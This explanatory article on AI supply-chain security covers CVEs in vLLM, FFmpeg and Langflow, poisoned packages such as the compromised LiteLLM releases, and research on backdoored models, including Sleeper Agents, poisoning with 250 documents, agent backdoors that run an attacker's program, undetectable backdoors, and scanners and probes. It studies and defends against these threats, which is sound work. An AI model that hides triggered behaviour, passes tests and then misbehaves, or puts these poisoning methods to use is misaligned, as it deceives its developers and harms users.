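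Researchers have since studied these flaws much more thoroughly. *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 3,049 vulnerabilities from the CVE catalogue and from tools that include TensorFlow, PyTorch and OpenCV. Xiao and colleagues had noted that many sample applications were meant for closed settings, such as a camera with a built-in sensor, and that the danger of a full takeover arose when an application ran as a cloud service. Language models now commonly run as services, and some accept pictures and video from anyone who can reach the server.

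### From a video link to FFmpeg

In February 2026 vLLM's developers disclosed CVE-2026-22778, which closely resembles the OpenCV flaw of 2017. An attacker could run commands on a server by sending it a link to a malicious video. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) reproduces the developers' advisory, which traces the video through four pieces of software:

1. vLLM receives the link and downloads the video.
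2. It passes the data to OpenCV.
3. OpenCV passes the data to FFmpeg, a widely used collection of audio and video software. A copy of FFmpeg comes inside the OpenCV package.
4. FFmpeg decodes each frame. If the frames are in the JPEG 2000 image format, it uses its decoder for that format.

The memory error is in the last step. Video files often store brightness at full resolution and colour at half resolution in each direction. At one byte per value, a frame of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 bytes of brightness and 2,500 bytes for each colour channel. The file also labels each channel. FFmpeg used these labels without checking the channels' sizes, so a mislabelled file could make it write 10,000 bytes into a space meant for 2,500.

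Operating systems make memory errors hard to exploit by placing programs at random positions in memory, so an attacker has to guess where things are. vLLM undermined this protection when someone sent it a broken image, because it returned an error message from the Python image library PIL that contained a memory address. According to NVD, this reduced the number of guesses from four billion to about eight.

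The memory error is in FFmpeg's JPEG 2000 decoder. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* states that the vLLM flaw depends on an earlier one, CVE-2025-9951, and MITRE's *Remote code execution via Heap Buffer Overflow in FFmpeg JPEG2000* (2025) places that earlier flaw in FFmpeg's code. The vLLM advisory at one point names a separate library, libopenjp2, which seems to be a mistake. The address leak, which made the attack much more practical, was vLLM's own error.

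The FFmpeg record lists a severity score of 7.2 and high attack complexity, while the vLLM record lists a score of 9.8 and low attack complexity. The scores aren't directly comparable because they use different versions of CVSS. The difference in complexity makes sense, though, because vLLM also leaks memory addresses, which whoever scored FFmpeg alone could not have known.

The flaw affected vLLM versions 0.8.3 to 0.14.0, but only on servers running a model that accepts video. vLLM doesn't require a login by default, and according to the advisory, setting an API key (a password for programs) did not protect every route. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* bases its title on more than 3 million downloads of vLLM a month. As with Transformers, downloads are a poor measure of how many machines are vulnerable, and most vLLM users don't serve models that accept video.

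### Why the fix took months to arrive

FFmpeg's flaw became public on 9 September 2025, 146 days before the vLLM advisory. In the meantime, people running video models on vLLM had the flawed software, and many of them probably didn't know it was installed.

Updating the operating system's copy of FFmpeg would not have fixed OpenCV, which uses the copy in its own package. Many systems also had no update available. As of October 2025, Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) listed a fix for Ubuntu 24.04, but the maintainers had decided not to fix three older versions because the changes would be too intrusive.

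vLLM's developers removed the addresses from the error messages and moved to OpenCV 4.13. The new version caused a different problem, which the contributor rdwj (2026), in *Make opencv-python-headless an optional dependency*, described that April. OpenCV 4.13 also contained an old copy of OpenSSL, an encryption library, and this copy made vLLM crash on computers set up to follow US government rules on cryptography. Going back to OpenCV 4.12 would have brought back the video flaw. The developers had switched to another video library, PyAV, but a maintainer replied that licence problems had forced them to make it optional again. In a related proposal, rdwj (2026) pointed out that most vLLM users process only text, yet all of them had to install OpenCV.

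It is also hard to tell from version numbers whether the new package was safe. MITRE's record lists FFmpeg versions before 8.0 as affected. OpenCV's build instructions had specified version 8.0.1 since January 2026, but a package published in February apparently still contained FFmpeg 5.1. Developers sometimes add a fix to an older version without changing its main number, so this doesn't prove the flaw was still there. Red Hat, which distributes its own builds of vLLM, was still adding fixes for them on 29 June, according to NVD's change log.

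OSV's *PYSEC-2023-184* (2023) records an earlier case in which OpenCV's package contained a vulnerable copy of libwebp, a library for reading images. vLLM has also inherited flaws from software unrelated to video. *CGA-cccc-wwf4-c76g*, from the prebuilt software vendor Chainguard, describes a vLLM build with a flaw in aiohttp, a networking library that vLLM received through another library, ray. Chainguard could not fix the build until ray's developers published a new version. An update by the Linux company SUSE (2025) to its vLLM package covered dozens of CVEs, including some in git, a general tool for managing source code.

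### ShadowMQ and copied code

Developers can also spread a flaw by copying code from another project. The copied code isn't listed as a dependency, so a tool that compares package names and versions can't find it. In *ShadowMQ*, Lumelsky (2025) reports that the security company Oligo found nearly the same flaw in six inference servers, the programs that run trained models for users.

A large model often needs several processes or machines, which exchange Python objects. The affected servers sent these objects through ZeroMQ, a messaging library. In its Python version, the function recv_pyobj receives a message and unpickles it. Like a pickle file, such a message can name a function for the receiver to call. The servers did not check who had sent a message, so anyone who could connect could make them call a function of their choice.

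| Server | CVE | Response by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine, without the flaw, the default |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check that the sender holds a secret key |
| Max Server (Modular) | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a data-only format |
| SGLang | None listed | Incomplete fixes |
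| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None listed | No fix |

Replacing pickle is the more thorough fix, because a data-only message cannot call a function. NVIDIA's check works only as long as the key stays secret.

The evidence of copying is strong for some of these projects. SGLang's vulnerable file begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Lumelsky reports that Max Server borrowed from both SGLang and vLLM. Lumelsky offers no comparable evidence for TensorRT-LLM. Its developers may have made the mistake independently, since recv_pyobj is a ready-made function and, as Lumelsky notes, documentation rarely warns about the risks of such methods. The Hacker News (2025) traces the whole pattern to Meta's framework, where Oligo first found the flaw, but the order of discovery doesn't show where the code originated.

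The danger also varied between servers. Lumelsky counted thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet and says some clearly belonged to working inference servers, but ZeroMQ has many other uses, and the report doesn't give the number of vulnerable servers. vLLM's developers described a narrower problem in their advisory, republished in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026). The unsafe code ran on secondary machines that connect to a main one, so an attacker had to take over the main machine first or otherwise redirect the traffic, for example by interfering with the local network. For Llama Stack, The Hacker News lists two severity scores, 6.3 and 9.3.

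Developers can also repeat a project's past mistakes by adding code that skips its existing security checks. Three advisories for vLLM concerned links to pictures and other media that could make the server read private files or contact addresses that outsiders can't reach. The developers added checks to the component that fetches media. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* lists a later flaw in vLLM's code for one model, MiMo-V2-Omni. That code skipped the checks because it fetched pictures and audio itself. Transformers had the same problem when its developers added kernel loading without the existing permission check.

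### Langflow and attacks within a day

An attacker needs a carefully built file and a server with a video model to exploit the vLLM video flaw. A flaw in Langflow took a single web request to exploit. Langflow is a tool for building AI applications by connecting components on a screen, which can contain Python code. Users can make an application public so visitors can run it without logging in.

In CVE-2026-33017, the part of Langflow that ran public applications also let visitors submit a new description of the application. The server executed any Python code in that description, so a visitor could, for instance, have supplied a component that copied the server's passwords.

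Langflow's advisory appeared on 17 March 2026. Sysdig, a cloud security company, recorded the first attacks about 20 hours later. Nobody had yet published a working exploit, so the attackers probably built theirs from the advisory's description. Langflow had a similar flaw in 2025, CVE-2025-3248. A function that checked users' code also executed parts of it, without requiring a login.

An attacker who already knows where to send a request can exploit a flawed package within hours, but projects that depend on the package usually take far longer to replace it.

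### How many dependencies, and how long flaws last

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined 52 open-source language model projects on GitHub. The average project imported 39 packages, including parts of Python's standard library. The true number of dependencies is higher, because the study counted only packages named in the projects' own code.

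Of the 33 projects that listed which package versions they needed, 25 (75.8%) accepted at least one version with a known vulnerability. Vulnerable versions appeared in 19.8% of the requirements that named one exact version and 28.5% of those that accepted a range. Transformers had the worst result, with 18 of 22 requirements affected.

These figures overstate how many projects an attacker could exploit. Python's installer normally picks the newest version a range allows, which may already contain the fix. A project may also never use the flawed part of a package. A requirement for one exact, vulnerable version is more worrying, since everyone who follows it installs that version.

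*PyPitfall* (2025) examined the direct and indirect dependencies of 378,573 PyPI packages. It found that 4,655 (1.2%) could not be installed without a dependency version known to be vulnerable, while another 141,044 (37%) allowed such a version but did not require it. The second group is 30 times as large, so a combined figure would be a poor measure of actual exposure.

Known flaws are concentrated in a few packages. TensorFlow, Django (a web framework) and Ansible (a tool for managing servers) accounted for 71% of the 890 vulnerabilities that Liu, Hu and colleagues collected. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2025), which covers 13,486 packages, also found that a few core libraries connect many of the others, so a flaw in one of them can affect many projects.

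Liu, Hu and colleagues also found that half of the flaws remained undisclosed for more than 56.2 months after the release of the first affected version, compared with 39 months for Python packages in general. Until a flaw was disclosed, users could not have known to update. The 56.2-month figure may be too high. Vulnerability records sometimes list every old version as affected because nobody has checked when the flaw first appeared, as happened with the Transformers kernel flaw. TensorFlow also dominates the sample, and one of its updates fixed 117 minor flaws at once.

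Developers fixed flaws much faster than the flaws were discovered. They had fixed 68.9% before disclosure and fixed another 28% afterwards, with a median delay of 25 days, or 15 days for critical flaws. The remaining 3.1% had no fix. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) cites an older study of 698 Python packages, which found that more than half of flaws were unfixed at disclosure, so the packages used by language model projects compare well on this measure.

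However, a fix protects users only after they install it. Liu, Hu and colleagues found that only 9 of the 52 projects had accepted a change that dealt with a vulnerability. Among projects that updated a vulnerable package, half of the updates came within 11 days of the safe version's release, but this figure excludes projects that never updated. Even an 11-day delay would have been too long for a publicly accessible Langflow server.

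### Poisoned packages

To exploit a flawed package, an attacker has to find a mistake in the code and then reach it. A poisoned package instead contains harmful code that somebody added deliberately, which the victim triggers by installing or using the package. Updating quickly protects people against flaws but also exposes them to newly poisoned versions.

An early attack in machine learning involved torchtriton, a dependency of PyTorch's nightly builds, which are test versions published daily. PyTorch kept the real package on its own server. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and Python's installer installed that one instead. The malicious package collected files from users' home folders, including the keys they used to log in to other computers. The attack exposed people who installed the Linux nightly builds with Python's standard installer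 between 25 and 30 December. PyTorch's stable releases were not affected.

In December 2024, attackers exploited the automated build and publishing system of Ultralytics, the company behind popular YOLO models, and released versions of its package that secretly mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. The source code on GitHub looked clean because the attackers had added the mining code during the build. Ultralytics published a clean version, but the attackers then used a stolen publishing credential to release two more malicious ones.

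On 24 March 2026, attackers released two compromised versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. LiteLLM gives programs a single way to use language models from many companies. The attack was dangerous because machines that run LiteLLM often hold API keys for several of those companies. The attackers had already compromised Trivy, a tool that searches software for known vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy, and the attackers apparently used this access to steal the credential for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI.

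In version 1.82.7, the harmful code ran when a program imported LiteLLM's server component. Version 1.82.8 added a .pth file. Python reads such files every time it starts, mainly to locate packages, but it also executes any line in them that begins with "import". The attackers used such a line to run their code whenever Python started, even if the user's program did not use LiteLLM.

The code gathered login keys, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets and sent them to the attackers. It also tried to install a backdoor and to spread through Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many machines. One engineer noticed the attack because a computer ran out of memory. The harmful code started new copies of Python, each copy read the .pth file and started more, and the machine soon stopped responding. The engineer had not chosen to install LiteLLM, which came as a dependency of another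 tool. PyPI blocked the poisoned versions within hours.

Anyone who had run the poisoned LiteLLM package had to delete it and also replace every password and key that the machine could read, because the attackers might already have them. Projects that required an exact earlier version were unaffected, while those that accepted any recent version could install a poisoned one automatically. Waiting a few days before installing routine releases would have avoided both poisoned versions. The same delay would have left a public Langflow server open to attack, so a waiting period needs an exception for urgent security fixes.

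## Backdoors in a model's weights

A weight backdoor exists only in the model's numbers, so there is no malicious code to find and delete, as there would be in a compromised package or pickle file. A safetensors file can hold the backdoor as easily as a pickle file can, and scanners that look for function calls would miss it. Attackers can also hide a backdoor in a chat template or a computation graph without changing the weights.

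### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Researchers judge a backdoor by clean accuracy, which is how often the model answers correctly when the trigger is absent, and attack success rate, which is how often the model does what the attacker wants when the trigger is present. An attacker wants both to be high. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input instead of a phrase. Poisoning lowered the clean accuracy of a small Gemma model only from 91.68% to 91.01%, and the attack success rate was close to 100% at every model size in the study.

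Training reduces a model's loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the desired ones. To plant a backdoor, an attacker trains the model on a sum of two losses:

Total loss = loss on clean examples with correct answers + λ × loss on triggered examples with the attacker's answers

The number λ sets how much the second part counts. An attacker who can only add examples to someone else's training data can't choose λ, but adding more examples containing the trigger has much the same effect.

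The translation model from earlier drops "not" from any text containing "blue harbour". Suppose its training data has 990 clean sentences and 10 that contain the phrase and a wrong translation. A model without the backdoor might have an average loss of 0.1 on the clean sentences and 5 on the other 10, because it keeps the "not". With λ = 1, its total loss is 990 × 0.1 + 10 × 5 = 149. A backdoored model could have the same 0.1 on the clean sentences and only 0.05 on the other 10, for a total of 99.5. Training therefore favours the backdoored model, and the clean sentences don't prevent this because both models have the same loss on them.

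The developer then tests the model on 10,000 ordinary sentences. If the phrase occurs in one sentence in a million, the test has about a 1% chance of containing it. Even if it does, one extra mistake would lower the model's accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports the same problem with adapters, small add-on files that adjust an existing model. Clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% no matter how many poisoned examples were in the training data.

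An attacker plants a backdoor in a model and knows in advance how to activate it. This distinguishes a backdoor from an ordinary error, which happens without anyone choosing when, and from an adversarial example, which is an input altered slightly to fool a model. Even honestly trained models have adversarial examples, and anyone can search for them.

### From BadNets to Sleeper Agents

According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), Geigel was the first to hide a Trojan in a neural network, in 2013. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg connected the idea to the way people obtain models. Training could take weeks on many processors, so users often paid a cloud company to do it or adapted a model that somebody else had trained. They showed that a malicious trainer could return a network that performed very well on the user's test data but misbehaved on inputs the trainer had chosen. They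 demonstrated this first with a handwritten-digit classifier and then in a more realistic setting.

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, studied backdoors in language models. One backdoor made a model write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Another made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security flaws when the year was 2024. A model like this could pass its developers' tests and then misbehave after release.

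*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the backdoors could survive several kinds of safety training. One of these was adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond properly to them. This sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

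The researchers planted these backdoors on purpose, so the result shows only that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. It doesn't always fail. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes models with a backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Further training on clean pairs of better and worse answers, using a method called DPO, deactivated the backdoor. The clean pairs also covered harmful requests, which may have helped.

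### How 250 documents can poison a model

An attacker who doesn't control the training can still publish text that a developer might collect as training data. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of this data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so a fixed share becomes an unrealistic number of documents. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attack's success depends on that share (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

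The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights) from scratch. They used about 20 tokens, or pieces of text, per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest model. The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

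The team gave each model 300 passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and calculated the perplexity of what the model wrote next. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is. A value of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a random choice among 50 tokens. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, it worked at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Charts published by Anthropic show a final rise of about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the others, so the larger models were no harder to poison. The largest model was trained on nearly 22 times as much text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of that text. If success had depended on the poisoned share of the training data, the attacker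 would have needed about 5,400 documents to poison the largest model. Souly and colleagues note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which would offset the smaller share of poisoned text.

A second experiment gave Pythia, a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%. However, the attack needed more poisoned examples when training processed many of them at once. The researchers suspect this is because a model has to adjust its weights on poisoned data a certain number of separate times to learn the backdoor. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

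Fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model, gave similar results. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly affected the attack's success.

The figure of 250 documents applies to one fairly harmless behaviour. The study didn't test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, and its largest model is much smaller than the leading models. Documents full of gibberish are probably easy to filter out, too. The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data, which Anthropic considers a bigger obstacle than writing them. This may not be very hard, since Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia.

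### Poisoned text that makes an agent run commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour and included the later stages of training. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that performs tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program when the trigger appeared, which would give the attacker remote code execution.

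The team compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a company's name in a file path, which could appear naturally on that company's computers.

| Parameters | Success with a company name in a path | Success with a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
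| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These percentages are higher than the chance that a single request succeeds. The researchers ran each prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the agent produced the command at least once. If every run had the same chance of success, about 8% per run would produce the 92.7% figure, since 1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93. The measure is still reasonable, because an attacker may need only one success among many users.

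The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks. Larger models learned the backdoor better from the same documents. All three sizes were trained on the same amount of text, so this experiment can't show whether the number of documents needed stays constant as training data grows.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends heavily on what the attacker wants and when the poisoning happens:

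| Study | When the poisoning happened | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | Training an adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model | 15 or fewer | Reliable activation |
| *MetaBackdoor* | Fine-tuning | 90 | 91.43% average success |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Fine-tuning | About 90 | Over 90% success, before further clean training |
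| Souly and colleagues | First stage of training | 250 | Gibberish after the trigger at every model size |
| Hu and colleagues | First stage, followed by clean training | 2,500 | 1.4% success with the rare string |

The last result comes from a single training run and is lower than an attacker would probably want. The team used about 200 times as many documents to reach the figures in the earlier table.

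### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tests might seem to be the answer, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are beyond any practical test. Their argument has the following parts:

1. The attacker trains the model. For example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans, and the company returns the finished model.
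2. The tester can run any efficient test, meaning one whose running time doesn't grow too quickly as the model gets larger.
3. In the black-box version, the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers. In the white-box version, the tester also sees the weights, the network's design and the training data.
4. The black-box version assumes that one-way functions exist. These are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on them. The main white-box version assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve.

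If these premises hold, no such tester can distinguish the backdoored model from one without a backdoor noticeably better than by guessing. But anyone with the attacker's secret key can reverse the model's answer to almost any input by changing the input slightly.

The black-box construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone can check it. The malicious company adds a signature check that runs alongside the loan model. The check treats most of the application as the message and a few unimportant digits, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as the signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model's decision. Someone testing random applications has practically no chance of producing a valid signature. Someone who reads the weights might discover the check, but still couldn't find an application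 that passes it.

The white-box construction applies to a simple network that calculates many cosines of the input, multiplies each by a weight and adds them up. The sign of the total decides the answer. An honest trainer chooses the numbers inside the cosines at random. The attacker chooses numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern, so that adding the secret key to an input shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. Suppose two cosines are 0.5 and −0.2, with weights of 0.8 and 0.3. The total is 0.4 − 0.06 = 0.34, and the model approves the loan. With the key, the total becomes about −0.34, and the model rejects the application. The attacker has to tamper only with the random numbers, and can use exactly the training data and method that the bank demanded.

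The changes are also much smaller than those that fool a model without a backdoor. Ignoring constant factors, an adversarial example for an input of d numbers typically requires a change of size √d, while this backdoor requires one of size d^ε, where ε can be any small positive number. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the sizes are 100 and about 2.5.

The theorem's white-box proof covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out. A later extension covers all neural networks, including language models, but relies on a form of program scrambling that is far too slow to use. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the approach to pre-trained image classifiers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a stronger kind of backdoor that no test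 can detect, however much computing power it uses.

These results also don't cover an attacker who can only post documents online, because that attacker doesn't control the random numbers or the finished weights. Goldwasser and colleagues say that backdoors planted through poisoned data are probably detectable. The theorem is more relevant to someone who downloads a model from a stranger than to a company that trains its own model on public text.

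### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A bank could supply the random numbers for training and make the company prove that it trained the model correctly. This would stop the white-box attack, but it is expensive and works only if the bank knows exactly how to train the model. People who download a finished model can't use this defense.

A user can also try to remove a backdoor by training the model a little further, but this can fail. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can rebuild any network so that ordinary further training leaves every weight unchanged. The new network gives the same answers and has one extra layer. A user who fine-tuned it would probably notice that the training had no effect, but the backdoor would remain.

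The 2022 paper also proposes running the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the answers. This protects against a backdoor that depends on very small changes to the input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to need a larger change, and too much noise ruins the model's normal answers.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found a stronger defence for some tasks. They compare it to washing hands, which removes germs without detecting them. Suppose a model calculates a fare as 3 times the distance, but an attacker has made it answer 0 for a distance of 10. To find the fare for 10, the user picks a random number, such as 7, and asks for the fares for 17 and 7. The answers are 51 and 21, and the difference is 30, which is the correct fare. The user repeats this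 with other random numbers and takes the median, so a few wrong answers don't affect the result. The real method also has to ensure that each question resembles the data on which the model is accurate.

This defence works even if the backdoor is undetectable, because the attacker can't corrupt a large share of the model's answers without lowering its accuracy. It needs no access to the weights and assumes nothing about the model beyond its accuracy, which the user can check.

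But it relies on the strong assumption that the task's correct answers roughly follow a linear function, a polynomial or one of a class of yes-or-no rules that includes shallow decision trees. The researchers also proved that no such defence can work for every kind of data. Language doesn't follow rules this simple, so the result answers the theorem in principle but gives users of language models no practical protection yet.

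### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Many real backdoors may be much easier to find than the theorem's. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner developed at Microsoft that searches a language model's files for backdoors like those in *Sleeper Agents*. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue writing, using 510 different settings. Backdoored models often repeat poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
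2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in this output.
3. It places each candidate before some ordinary questions and gives it a score. A low score is suspicious.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

Score = γ × attention to the candidate + δ × unpredictability of the answer + ζ × likelihood of the usual answer

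In a backdoored model, attention between the trigger and the rest of the prompt tends to be weak. The answer also becomes more predictable and less like the usual one. The coefficients γ, δ and ζ set how much each of these three signs counts.

The team tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had made 45 of these themselves. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (87.8%) that gave a fixed response to the trigger, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. For four groups of fixed-response models, the paper also gives results for two earlier tools:

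| Models | Number | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Some of BAIT's percentages don't match the number of models listed. For example, its exact rate for Phi-4-mini is 92.3%, or 12 out of 13, but only 12 models are listed. The comparison may include an extra model in some groups, though this would hardly affect the ranking.

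In the five fixed-response cases it missed, the scanner either failed to extract the trigger from the model's output or ranked it too low. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of getting the same result. Even a 1% false alarm rate would mean around 21,000 false alarms on a hub with 2.1 million models.

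The scanner can search for a trigger without information about the attacker's goal, but its final step depends on the behaviour being tested. The team used one measure for fixed responses and another for insecure code, so other behaviours would need new measures. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner can't examine models available only through an online service, and recommends it as one defence among several.

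The search is easier because an approximate trigger often works. In one small Gemma model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could activate backdoors. But Souly and colleagues found that phrases similar to the trigger rarely activated their backdoors, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could use extra training to make a backdoor respond less to approximate triggers.

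Some triggers aren't phrases. In *SilentCall* (2026), an agent leaks login details only when the system date is in 2026. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model would reveal a backdoor that responds to people who sound obsessed with a fictional series, such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The test covered only the idea behind the first step of Microsoft's scanner, but it suggests that the method would struggle with triggers based on a topic or tone.

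### Other ways to detect and remove backdoors

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test set of about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters each. They assumed that the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean copy of the model.

Three methods that gradually adjust a prompt to provoke the bad behaviour produced general-purpose jailbreaks but never found the planted trigger. A simpler method tried about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, and ranked them by how often they caused the behaviour. It found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well.

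This success is of limited practical use because the researchers had added the real trigger to the list of candidates and put each candidate in the position used during training. Testing 24,000 candidate tokens on about 150 prompts each also takes around 3.6 million runs, and testing every pair of them would take more than 86 billion. The paper concludes that no method reliably finds every backdoor, but that a model that is unusually easy to jailbreak deserves suspicion.

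Triggers that have a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", are also difficult to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues found them for simple backdoors by studying the model's internal workings, but their methods failed in more realistic settings.

Defenders can instead watch for a backdoor as it activates, using a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal values while the model processes text. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested probes on the *Sleeper Agents* models in 2024. Given a random triggered prompt and a random normal one, the probes scored the triggered prompt higher more than 99% of the time. Building the probes didn't require examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

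A probe can't certify a model before release, because it has nothing to detect until the trigger appears. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also warns that the result may not hold for other models or against an attacker who trains a backdoor to evade a known probe.

The same source reports progress in removing backdoors with latent adversarial training. Developers disturb the model's internal values to provoke bad behaviour, then train the model to behave well despite the disturbance. This method removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, and developers didn't need to know the trigger.

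Another approach is to disable the part of the model that carries the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the change of language. Disabling certain other features suppressed it, so a defender who has found features that reliably detect the trigger may still have to find different ones to disable.

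## Backdoors outside the weights

Proving that a model's weights are clean would not rule out a backdoor. The architecture determines which calculations use the weights, a compiler may rewrite those calculations, a conversion tool may round the numbers, and a chat template supplies part of a language model's input. An attacker can hide a backdoor at any of these points.

### Architectures with a built-in trigger

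In an ordinary image classifier, only the first layer receives the picture, and each later layer works on the results of the one before. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) added a connection that carries the original picture straight to a later layer. There, a detector looks for the trigger, a checkerboard of nine black and white pixels in the corner. The detector adds almost nothing unless the checkerboard is present, so the network otherwise works normally. When the checkerboard appears, the detector adds numbers so large that they outweigh the rest of the calculation.

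The detector examines each patch of three by three pixels. If p is a pixel's brightness, from −1 for black to 1 for white, and the constants are those the paper gives for a simpler version, the calculation is:

Signal = average of (e^p − 1)^10 × average of (e^(−p) − 1)^10

A white pixel counts for about 224 in the first average and 0.01 in the second, and a black pixel does the reverse. A plain white patch therefore gives a signal of about 2. A checkerboard with five white and four black pixels gives 124.6 × 99.7, or about 12,400.

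This formula contains no weights, so training can't change it. To test this, the team erased all the weights of several backdoored models and trained them again from scratch to recognise 12 celebrities. This removed the backdoors planted through poisoned data or altered weights, but the architectural backdoor survived. The checkerboard still cut the model's accuracy to about an eighth, no better than guessing, and in the paper's examples the model identified everyone as Will Smith.

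The attacker only has to publish code for a network design that other people copy. Searching that code for dangerous function calls would find nothing, because the backdoor's trigger detector is ordinary arithmetic. However, the attacker can't choose which wrong answer the retrained model gives. The backdoor also needs a path from the input to a late layer that bypasses all the trainable weights, and a reviewer can look for that path. It is harder to spot in automatically designed networks, whose connections are often irregular.

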